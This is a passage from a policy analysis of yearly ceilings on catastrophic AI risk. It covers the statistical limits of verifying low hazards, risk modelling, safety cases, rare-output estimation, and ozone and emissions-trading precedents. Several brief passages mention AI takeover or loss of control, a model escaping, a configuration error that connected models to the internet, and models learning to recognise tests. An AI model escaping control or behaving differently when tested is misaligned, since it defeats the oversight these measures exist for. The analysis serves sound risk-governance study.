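However the ceiling is lowered, someone has to check that the actual risk stays below it. A record of years without a catastrophe is not enough to show this for any ceiling discussed so far. If the hazard is p a year, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is e^(−pT), which drops to 5 percent when pT reaches about 3. T safe years therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only hazards above 3/T. It takes 300 safe years to show that the yearly hazard is below 1 percent, and 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

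Waiting doesn't help, because the ceiling falls faster than the evidence builds up. If a schedule never rises and totals 0.10, its ceiling in year n is at most 0.10/n, while n safe years can show only that the hazard is below 3/n. The safety record is at least 30 times too short in every year under any such schedule. It could be long enough only if the total were 3 or more, which would permit at least a 95 percent chance of catastrophe.

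A safe record also provides little evidence for distinguishing a low hazard from a higher one. Ten safe years are only 1.09 times as likely under a hazard of 0.1 percent a year as under 1 percent, and a safe century is 2.5 times as likely. Even these figures assume a constant hazard, but developers replace their AI systems every few months.

### The result from software engineering

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers began to take over flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system against a typical requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average for the first failure.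 With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

The two NASA researchers then examined two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the way failure rates fall as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment with six programs, the failure rate of one fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

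The other shortcut was redundancy. Several teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, simultaneous failures were far more common than independence would predict. Tests also cannot establish independence at the level required. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures.

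Butler and Finelli saw two options and found neither appealing. One was to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, and the other was to give up on showing by experiment that a system meets it.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year by a different route. Someone who starts with no view about a program's failure rate and sees the program run for t hours without failing should give it about even odds of running another t hours without failing. By that reasoning, five years of powerful AI without a catastrophe would justify only about even odds of avoiding one for the next five. This shows how little the record adds to what a regulator already believes. It is not an estimate of the danger, because a regulator would start with some view.

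The limit has exceptions. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### When the running example passes the limits

In the running example, the geometric ceiling falls to 1 in 10,000 a year after about 46 years, and the power-law ceiling after about 90. The US limit on core damage in a nuclear reactor is also 1 in 10,000 a year. A fleet of 100 reactors would need to run for 300 years without an accident to demonstrate that level, so operators instead calculate the risk from the ways that individual parts can fail. They have long records of pump and valve failures, but nobody has comparable records for the steps of an AI takeover.

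A higher first-year ceiling makes the problem arrive sooner. With a first-year ceiling of 5 percent and the same total of 0.10, the geometric ceiling reaches 1 in 10,000 in about 12 years and the power-law ceiling in about 43. A regulator might choose a high starting ceiling because early estimates are rough, but under the geometric schedule would then need very precise estimates within little more than a decade.

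The yearly cuts are also small compared with any likely error in the risk estimates. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, the geometric ceiling takes 23 years to fall by that much. Changes in risk may be easier to estimate than its level, because some errors cancel. If a developer halves the number of AI agents with access to its training systems, the risk from that access might roughly halve, whether it was 1 percent or 0.01 percent. A regulator could use such comparisons to check that the risk was falling, but not that it was below the ceiling.

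### How well can anyone estimate AI risk now?

The estimates of catastrophe cited earlier run from 5 percent, the low end of the median answers in surveys of AI researchers, to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent. Converted to cumulative hazard, the highest estimate is 27 times the lowest. The geometric ceiling takes 33 years to fall by that factor. The estimates cover different events and periods, so not all of the gap is disagreement.

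When assessors' estimates differ widely, the rule for combining them can decide whether the risk falls under the ceiling. Suppose five assessors put a year's risk at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 percent. The median is 0.3 percent, which would pass a 1 percent ceiling. The average is 1.29 percent, which would fail, and the highest estimate accounts for more than three quarters of it.

Risk models are meant to replace a single overall guess with many smaller ones. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small companies. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts first estimate these factors without AI, then how much they would change if an AI system reached a given benchmark score. A simulation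 combines the ranges of their estimates into a distribution of yearly harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking and compares human experts' estimates with those of language models playing the same role.

Murray and colleagues think the field is at an early stage. Few recorded harms trace directly to AI, so researchers have little to check a model against. Murray and colleagues consider biological weapons a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on how often they happen. But by the 3/T rule, ten years without an attack show only that such attacks happen less often than about three times a decade.

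Errors also multiply along the chain. Suppose a scenario has eight factors and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 22. If experts are too optimistic by a factor of three on all eight, the product is too low by a factor of more than 6,000.

All of this applies only to scenarios that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies this as the central limitation of current risk analysis, ahead of the difficulty of assigning probabilities. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters price them. This would leave fewer scenarios out, but any still missing would make the total too low. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that loss of control has no relevant historical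 data and that a single score can give a false sense of precision.

AI companies mostly avoid estimating risk in numbers. Their safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, and Murray and colleagues object that capability is only the source of a risk. Where companies do rate the risk itself, they use words such as Anthropic's "low", which nobody can compare with a ceiling of 0.5 percent. Murray and colleagues also point out that a vague prediction is hard to prove wrong, so nobody learns much from it. The year's losses could prove wrong a prediction that AI will raise damage tenfold.

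A compromise is to use bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as 0.1 to 1 percent. Bands would suit the precision of current estimates better than words or exact figures. They would also suit a schedule of large, infrequent cuts, because the geometric ceiling would enter a new band only once every 23 years.

### What safety cases add

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked how sure a reader could be of one. They examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system could not help hackers much. The fragment had seven parts that all had to hold, so 95 percent confidence in its conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each part. They think that would be very hard to reach, especially for parts that predict future events,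 and that a full safety case would be harder still. Reducing the doubt about the same fragment to 1 in 10,000 would require 99.9986 percent confidence in each part.

Doubt about a safety case limits how low a risk it can establish. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly risk at 0.01 percent, and the regulator is 95 percent confident in its argument but thinks the risk would be 1 percent if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.06 percent, six times the figure in the safety case. Most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To bring the overall figure down to 0.02 percent, the regulator would need 99 percent confidence.

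Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better than one long chain. Two independent arguments, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, would both be wrong only 0.25 percent of the time. But Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs gives a reason not to assume independence. Two arguments may both assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, and if that assumption is wrong, both fail.

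### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

The best-measured part of the problem is how often a model produces a specified kind of output. Testers might try a few thousand requests before release, while users send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method that covers part of that gap. Even a request that a model almost always refuses has some small chance of getting a harmful answer. They measured that chance for each request in a test set, then used the ten highest values to fit a line for how the extremes grow with the number of requests. From 900 requests they forecast the highest chance among 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

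Other methods make the rare event more common and then correct the estimate to account for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples its answers, and reweights each one by how likely the original model was to give it. This produces estimates of probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would probably contain no harmful answers.

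Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went much further by altering the model's weights. They estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and could check their estimates against independent reference values. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, a small model, 95 percent of estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the truth.

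Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show how such methods fail. On small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method based on the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. An assessor who relied on the search methods could certify a dangerous system as having no risk.

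These methods cannot yet check whether a yearly ceiling is met. Suppose the world's AI systems carry out a billion tasks a day, any of which could in principle start a catastrophe. To keep the yearly risk to 1 percent, the chance per task could be no more than about 3 in 100 trillion, roughly 36,000 times smaller than the lowest probability Yang and colleagues estimated. The researchers also specified each event in advance and could recognise it in the output, whereas a takeover might consist of many actions that each look harmless.

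Assessors using present methods therefore probably cannot distinguish a yearly risk of 1 percent from 0.1 percent. Even if they could match the factor-of-16 error from GPT-2, an estimate of 0.1 percent would be compatible with a risk anywhere from 0.006 to 1.6 percent. They could plausibly distinguish 10 percent from 0.1 percent, particularly where the danger comes from a narrow set of testable behaviours.

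### A formality or a ban

Once the ceiling is below what assessors can distinguish, whether a developer passes depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose estimates are unbiased and fall within a factor of ten of the truth 95 percent of the time. A developer whose actual risk is three times the ceiling would still get an estimate below the ceiling, and so pass, about 17 percent of the time. If it could commission three independent assessments and submit the lowest, it would pass about 44 percent of the time. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. Under such conditions, reported estimates could keep falling with the ceiling even if the actual risk did not.

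The regulator could instead require 95 percent confidence that the risk is below the ceiling. With the same errors, a developer's estimate would have to be about one-seventh of the ceiling, a level the geometric schedule reaches 19 years later. If errors could be as large as a factor of 100, the estimate would have to be 1/48 of the ceiling, which the schedule reaches 39 years later. When no method can produce an estimate that low, no developer can comply, and the ceiling amounts to a ban.

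Some people would welcome that, because they think nobody should operate a technology unless someone can show that it has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of ending human control. This is a serious position, but a government that holds it should pass a ban openly. A ban that arises from the limits of measurement would stop safe and unsafe developers alike and put great pressure on assessors to find lower numbers.

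### What could take the place of measuring the risk

One reply is to put the ceiling on something testers can count. If 3,000 attempts to extract help with a weapon all fail, the success rate for that kind of attempt is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. If three million attempts all fail, the rate is below 1 in a million with the same confidence. Testers can run millions of attempts, so a limit on the success rate could keep falling for a long time. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* also recommends a measurable substitute for now, but would give risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates become more reliable.

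But someone still has to decide how far the measured rate must fall for the risk of catastrophe to fall by 10 percent. That conversion is as uncertain as the original estimate, and attackers will look for methods outside the test set. For example, the system in Banerjee and Raju's *CENTRY* (2026) monitors an AI in use, infers risk ratings for its data, hardware and model, and adjusts the AI to keep within a risk budget. They prove that it complies under stated assumptions, but it does not observe the actual distribution of harm, so a developer could keep its ratings within budget while the actual risk far exceeded any budget set for it.

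Another reply is to demand more evidence as the stakes rise. Barrett and colleagues hold that the required confidence should grow with the danger a system poses. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software already specify how much checking each level of risk requires, but no such standard exists for frontier AI. A regulator could write one that required outside testing at a 1 percent ceiling, and both outside testing and a second, separately developed safety argument at 0.1 percent. Developers could act on these requirements, but meeting them would not show that the risk had fallen tenfold. Ashmore also warns that people who merely follow a standard may miss further chances to reduce risk.

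Arguments from design do not rely on failure statistics. A developer might argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe because it lacks the skills, or because the controls around it would stop any attempt. For simple software, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. No one can do this for the behaviour of a large AI model, but it may be possible for the software that confines the model. Such a proof would still depend on its assumptions, and it would not have covered the configuration error that connected Claude models to the internet.

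Designing a system to receive fewer inputs can also make it easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of tests, while one receiving a single input a month would need only 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight computer cannot work with so few inputs, but an AI developer could limit how often its systems have the chance to do irreversible harm. For example, it could allow them to change their own training only through a few reviewed requests a year. Testers could then run each type of request many thousands of times. They would still need realistic tests and a reliable way to recognise a bad answer, and both get harder as models learn to recognise tests.

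### Stopping at the verifiable limit

The most direct response is to stop lowering the ceiling once nobody can check whether it is met. Ladkin (2005) similarly advises engineers to give up claims of very low software failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. The regulator would avoid both empty certificates and an accidental ban, but the annual ceilings would no longer sum to a finite total. The table shows the consequences of stopping the running example's geometric ceiling at different levels, assuming the actual risk stays at the ceiling.

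| Ceiling stops falling at | Year it stops | Permitted chance of catastrophe by year 100 | By year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 23 | 15.4% | 65.6% |
| 0.01% | 46 | 9.9% | 17.7% |
| Never | – | 9.5% | 9.5% |

If assessors could verify annual risks down to 0.01 percent, stopping the ceiling's decline there would barely raise the permitted chance of catastrophe over the first century. Stopping at 0.1 percent would raise it by about 6 percentage points compared with the full schedule. Stopping at 1 percent, which may be closer to what assessors can verify today, would lose nearly all the protection that a falling ceiling offers.

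The regulator could soften this by keeping a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which British safety regulators already use. Developers would have to adopt every safety measure unless its cost was out of proportion to its benefit, even though nobody could confirm the resulting level of risk. But Ashmore considers numbers important for showing that a developer has met that duty, so the measurement problem would remain.

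A pause in the cuts would be safer than a permanent stop. When the geometric ceiling reaches 0.1 percent in year 23, the remaining ceilings sum to 0.01, enough for ten years at that level. If the regulator held the ceiling there for five years while assessors improved their methods, it would then have to cut by 20 percent a year instead of 10 to stay within the total. Holding it for all ten years would use up the total.

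## What do the Montreal Protocol and emissions-trading caps show about limits that fall on a timetable?

No government has run a falling ceiling on AI risk, but governments have lowered limits on other dangers on a timetable for decades. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 brought rich countries' production and use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals to zero by 1996, apart from a few exemptions. The European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) limits greenhouse gases from power stations, factories, and some flights and ships, and its main cap has fallen almost every year since 2013. Both regimes limit tonnes of gas, and their usefulness as a guide to regulating AI depends on how much their success relied on that.

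### How the Montreal Protocol reached zero

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol limits each country's consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys.

The original 1987 text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* set three steps for developed countries. It froze consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then lowered the limit to 80 percent of that level from July 1993. The last step, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* summarises it, was a 50 percent cut by 1998. The schedule went no lower, so its annual limits would have added up to an infinite total if continued indefinitely.

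Within a few years the evidence against CFCs had become much stronger, and DuPont, the largest producer, had announced that it would stop making them. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The resulting treaty text, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), limits CFCs to 25 percent of the 1986 level, then to zero from 1 January 1996.

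| Version | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 2000 onwards | Total permitted after 1994, in years of 1986 consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | Unlimited |
| London, 1990 | 50% | 50% | 15% | 0 | 1.45 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

An unusual rule made these changes quick. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Tightening the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers requires only an adjustment, which the parties make on the basis of regular scientific and technical assessments. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it.

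The first substitutes for CFCs needed limits too. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do much less damage to ozone than CFCs, so the parties let industry use them for a time and added them to the timetable in 1992. SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* gives an older version of that timetable, in which developed countries cut HCFCs by 35 percent by 2004, 65 percent by 2010 and 90 percent by 2015, while developing countries face no limit until 2016 and reach zero in 2040. In 2007 the parties raised the 2010 cut to 75 percent, moved the developing countries' freeze up to 2013 and required those countries to make a 97.5 percent cut by 2030.

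Developing countries had a separate timetable for CFCs. They froze consumption in 1999 at their average for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. They cut it to 50 percent of that level in 2005 and 15 percent in 2007, and reached zero in 2010, 14 years after the developed countries. Developed countries paid for a fund that covered the developing countries' extra costs.

Two other provisions kept the system working. Parties could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so producers could not escape the limits by moving to one, and a country that stayed out lost access to suppliers and customers. After the phase-out, the parties could still approve production for uses that were essential for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. The main such use was asthma inhalers.

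Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was high. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that the 197 parties had together cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent by 2011, and that developing countries had cut theirs by more than 87 percent. But there was at least one serious violation. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

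### A cap that loses a fixed tonnage each year

The European cap is the number of allowances the EU issues, each of which permits the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Companies must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit, and can trade allowances with each other. According to the European Commission, the yearly reduction factor was 1.74 percent until 2020 and 2.2 percent from 2021. It rose to 4.3 percent for 2024 to 2027 and will be 4.4 percent from 2028.

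These percentages apply to the average number of allowances issued per year from 2008 to 2012, not to the previous year's cap, so each factor removes the same tonnage every year. *Increasing Climate Protection Ambition*, from the German emissions trading authority (DEHSt), puts the current cut at 84 million allowances a year. A cap that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date.

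The EU tightened the factor because it had tightened its climate targets. A 2023 reform raised the target for the covered sectors from a 43 percent cut by 2030, compared with 2005, to 62 percent, according to the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2023). The reform raised the factor and also removed 90 million allowances in 2024 and 27 million in 2026 in one-off cuts.

The 2024 cap was about 1,386 million allowances. The second column below shows the cap after the scheduled cuts, assuming no further change in the sectors covered. The last two columns show the Commission's July 2026 proposal, assuming the new factors apply to the same base.

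| Year | Cap under current factor, million tonnes | Cut from the year before | Cap under 2026 proposal | Cut from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 849 | 9% | 849 | 9% |
| 2035 | 419 | 17% | 488 | 13% |
| 2039 | 75 | 53% | 355 | 9% |
| 2040 | 0 | 100% | 322 | 9% |

A straight-line cap requires a larger percentage cut each year, whereas a geometric schedule requires the same percentage cut every year and a power-law schedule requires a smaller one each year. If the ceiling in the running example instead fell in a straight line from 1 percent to zero over 20 years, it would add up to the same 0.10, but the required cut would rise from 5 percent in the first year to 50 percent in the nineteenth and 100 percent in the twentieth. Nobody could make that last cut if older, widely available AI systems kept the annual hazard above zero.

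Emissions have stayed under the cap. Nissen, Cludius and colleagues (2025), in *Trends and projections in the EU-ETS in 2025*, found that emissions from power stations and industry fell from 2,093 million tonnes in 2005 to 1,033 million in 2024. With shipping, which joined in 2024, the total was about 19 percent below that year's cap. Total emissions fell by another 1.3 percent in 2025, according to Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026), and the Commission considers the system on track for its 2030 target. Airlines, however, emit well above their own smaller cap and buy allowances from the other sectors.

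But the cap was rarely hard to meet. The recession after 2008 and the heavy use of international credits left companies with far more allowances than they needed, and the average price in 2013 was only 4.33 euros a tonne. The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion surplus allowances since 2023 (The Brussels Times, *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*, 2026).

It is also unclear how much of the decline the cap caused. The European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions under the EU Emissions Trading System* credits carbon pricing, fuel switching and support for renewable energy. Emissions from the German factories in the system fell by 5.5 percent in 2025, which Umweltbundesamt attributes largely to the weak economy.

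The EU is reconsidering its steep cuts as they approach. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) says that keeping the current reduction factor would bring the cap to zero around 2040, and that this is neither realistic nor required by EU climate law. The Commission proposes a factor of 3.7 percent for 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 percent for 2036 to 2040. If the lower factor continued after 2040, the cap would reach zero around 2050, and the total emissions permitted after 2030 would rise from about 3.8 billion tonnes to 6.5 billion.

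CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) describes the political background in its title. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported that a leaked compromise would shield industry further, and that environmental groups warned it could undermine the 2040 target. The Ukrainian outlet European Pravda reported on 30 November that governments had left environment ministers, who were due to meet from 11 December, to set the date for industry to reach zero emissions. Ireland, which chairs the talks, wants governments to agree in December and a final deal with the European Parliament in early 2027, according to RMF24's *Szykuje się gigantyczny spór o ETS2. Polska zablokuje porozumienie?*.

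### How delay steepens the fall

Climate scientists use the same arithmetic for the whole world, because warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. If yearly emissions are E and the remaining budget is B, emissions that fall by a constant percentage must fall by E/B each year to stay within the budget. The same rule links a geometric ceiling on hazard to its total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, that required emissions to fall by 8 percent a year. Five more years at the same level would leave 300 billion tonnes and raise the required fall to 13 percent a year.

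Delay costs more when emissions are still growing, since each year of growth both uses up the budget and raises the level from which the fall must start. If emissions grow at rate r for d years before they begin to fall, the required rate of decline s is

s = E·e^(rd) / (B − E·(e^(rd) − 1)/r)

For AI, E is the current yearly hazard and B is the total hazard over all years. The table applies the formula to the running example, with the actual hazard starting at the first-year ceiling. It shows how much the hazard must fall each year once the decline begins.

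| Years before the decline begins | Hazard stays flat meanwhile | Hazard grows 10% a year | Hazard doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 11.6% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 18.4% | Impossible |
| 5 | 18.1% | 36.1% | Impossible |
| 8 | 39.3% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the hazard doubled every year, it would use up the whole total in just under three years, so a regulator who spent that time negotiating the schedule would have none of the total left to allocate.

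The formula assumes that growth can turn into decline overnight. Michael Raupach and colleagues proposed a smoother path in 2014, in which emissions start at their present growth rate and gradually bend downwards. Write N for the number of years the budget would last at today's emissions. The rate of decline that emissions eventually approach is then

m = (1 + √(1 + rN)) / N

In the running example N is 10. Even with no initial growth, the eventual rate of decline is 20 percent a year, twice the rate needed if the decline starts immediately. If the hazard is initially doubling every year, the eventual rate is 38 percent, and the hazard climbs to about 1.5 percent before it falls. A ceiling that starts falling on the first day is therefore harder to meet than it appears, unless developers are already below it or their hazard is already falling.

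### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Both regimes limit something that people can count. Governments report how many kilograms of CFCs their countries produce and trade. European companies report their emissions, independent verifiers check the reports, and the European Commission's *The EU Emission Trading System* describes compliance as very high. In their first year in the system, shipping companies handed in allowances for more than 99 percent of the emissions they had to cover. Scientists can also check the world's total CFC emissions through air samples, independently of governments, which is how they caught the CFC-11 violation. AI risk can only be estimated, and there is no equivalent of the atmosphere where evidence builds up of hazards that did not lead to disaster.

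A small number of producers also helped with CFCs, because governments could regulate a few large chemical companies. Having few producers isn't essential, though, since the European system covers thousands of sites and works because officials can check each one's emissions. For now, only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, but this helps less once a company publishes a model's weights. CFCs posed a partly similar problem, because the gas already inside old refrigerators and foams kept leaking for decades after production ended, and the treaty's limits on production could not stop it. But that stock shrinks as it leaks, while people can copy a published model without limit.

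The European figures give unusually direct evidence that emissions fall faster where companies have substitutes, because sectors with and without them faced the same carbon price. In 2024, emissions from electricity and heat fell by 10.7 percent, largely because wind, solar and nuclear power replaced coal and gas. Emissions from industry, which has fewer cheap alternatives, fell by 0.8 percent. Aviation, which has few alternatives to jet fuel, emitted about 15 percent more than the year before as traffic recovered.

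For AI, a substitute would be a system that does the same work with much less danger. Narrow models can replace general ones for some tasks, and older models can replace newer ones for others. The AI Futures Project's example is an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient. A company whose computing power doubles every six months would need about 20 months to make up for that loss. Chemical companies could sell HCFCs to the same customers at a tolerable cost, whereas an AI company that gave up 20 months of progress would probably lose many of its customers to competitors. Substitutes can also bring new dangers. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs and HCFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed on a timetable for those too.

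Both regimes had slack at the start, which gave them time. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, almost six years before its first real cut was due, and European companies had surplus emissions allowances for more than a decade. Whether AI developers would have any slack depends on whose estimate of the danger is right. In Gan's model, their risk would start above a 1 percent ceiling if the AI Futures Project is right, but well below it if the typical AI researcher is.

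AI also differs from both precedents in a way that matters more than any single condition. In Europe the regulated activity was shrinking, and under the Montreal Protocol it could shrink without taking its benefits away. People kept buying refrigerators while the CFCs inside them disappeared. Use of AI is growing fast, and no one has yet separated its benefits from its most dangerous capabilities. The nearest match within the European system is aviation, which is growing and has no ready substitute. It has stayed within the rules only by buying allowances from sectors that were shrinking. If all the AI developers under a ceiling are growing, none of them will have many allowances to sell.

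Some features of the Montreal Protocol would carry over to an AI agreement better than its timetable. A trade rule could deny advanced chips and cloud services to countries outside the agreement, although this would put little pressure on a country that makes enough of its own. Essential-use exemptions would be harder to copy. An inhaler releases only a small dose of gas, but a dangerous model kept running for medical research could still escape or end up in the wrong hands, so its risk would have to count against the ceiling. A later timetable for poorer countries would also be more dangerous. Developing countries used few CFCs when the treaty began, so a long delay did limited damage, but an AI developer only months behind the frontier may be nearly as dangerous as the leaders.

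### Tonnes stay in the air, but survived risk disappears

The analogy holds for the arithmetic, since hazards add up just as tonnes do, but people have different reasons to stay within each kind of total.

Carbon dioxide from past decades is still warming the planet, so a country that exceeds its carbon budget makes the problem visibly worse for its successors. A year of AI risk that passes without catastrophe leaves the survivors no worse off, so they may ask why their predecessors' risk-taking should limit them to a small remaining allowance. They could restart the schedule and, by their own calculation, accept the same 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe that the first generation accepted.

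If each generation reasons this way, the total is no longer finite. The running example's geometric schedule permits a cumulative hazard of about 0.063 in its first ten years. A regulator who restarted it every ten years would permit that much every decade, so the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent per century and would approach certainty over time. The European proposal to allow 6.5 billion tonnes after 2030 instead of 3.8 billion shows how readily lawmakers revise a total when steep cuts approach, even though the extra emissions would do lasting harm.

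The rules for changing a schedule therefore matter as much as its shape. The Montreal Protocol makes it easy to adjust its limits, and the parties used this to turn a CFC schedule with no finite total into one that ended at zero. An AI agreement could make tightening equally easy but require a larger majority to raise any ceiling or reset the total. That requirement would need to cover every change that permits more risk, because the European proposal would loosen the emissions cap through carbon-removal credits as well as through the reduction factor.

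## Should developers be allowed to save or borrow unused risk allowance?

The schedules so far treat each year's ceiling separately, so any allowance that developers don't use by the end of the year expires. Emissions-trading systems often let companies keep unused emissions allowances for later years, which regulators call banking. Borrowing means using a later year's allowance now.

Saving and borrowing both seem to suit a limit on catastrophic risk. Hazards add up across years, so moving allowance from one year to another doesn't change the permitted chance that the catastrophe ever happens. Developers could therefore take risks when they gain most from them. For example, a company might hold back in a year when its new models offer little and use the saved allowance later for a model that could speed up medical research.

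Suppose the ceilings are 1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on, as in the running example, and developers use only 0.5 percent in year 1. If they save the other 0.5 percent, their limit in year 2 rises from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, which is higher than the original year 1 ceiling. The later ceilings stay the same, and the total is still 10 percent.

However, banking would probably raise the actual total. Without it, developers who used half of every ceiling would incur a cumulative hazard of 0.05, or a 4.9 percent chance of catastrophe instead of the permitted 9.5 percent. With banking, they could later use the other half, which would eliminate this margin of safety.

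Saving unused allowance at least keeps the total hazard developers have incurred by any date within the sum of the ceilings up to then. Borrowing removes that protection. Developers who borrowed all of year 2's allowance could incur a 1.9 percent hazard in year 1, but would then have to bring their hazard to zero in year 2, which means switching off every system that could cause a catastrophe.

### How banking worked for sulphur dioxide

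The best record for banking comes from the US Acid Rain Program, which has capped sulphur dioxide from power stations since 1995. Each allowance permits one ton, and companies can keep unused allowances for later years. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's progress report *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2015), the large power stations covered by the first phase received about 38 million allowances from 1995 to 1999 and emitted about 26 million tons, leaving nearly 12 million allowances banked.

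The second phase started in 2000 with tighter limits and many more power stations. Emissions exceeded the yearly allocation in each of its first six years, by 12 percent in 2000 and by about 10 percent over the whole period. Companies covered the difference with allowances they had saved, and still had 6.1 million left at the end of the six years. The extra emissions were legal, and the cumulative total stayed within the cap.

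Many analysts thought companies had banked too many emissions allowances. Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues expected to find the same, but concluded in *Evaluation of Phase II Compliance with Title IV* that the amount banked was "reasonably optimal". They also found that power stations made most of their cuts as soon as each ton had a price. By 2002, the first-phase units had reduced emissions by 5.5 million tons, and 70 percent of that reduction came in 1995.

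The strongest argument for banking is that it rewards cuts below the limit. A saved allowance is worth money, so a power station already under its limit still gains by cutting further. By 2006 companies also expected stricter rules in the eastern states, and the EPA expected them to cut early and save more allowances as a result. Under an annual ceiling without banking, an AI developer at half its limit would have no comparable reason to reduce its risk further.

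### The European surplus

The European Union's system also allows banking, but much of its surplus had little to do with companies' efforts to cut emissions. Companies carried 1.75 billion allowances out of the 2008–2012 trading period, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). That is about 1.7 times what the covered power stations and factories emitted in 2024. The surplus came mainly from the recession and from companies' use of about 1.1 billion international credits.

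To absorb the surplus, the EU created the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. It works by fixed rules:

- If the surplus is above 1,096 million allowances, the EU withholds 24 percent of it from the next year's auctions and places it in the reserve.
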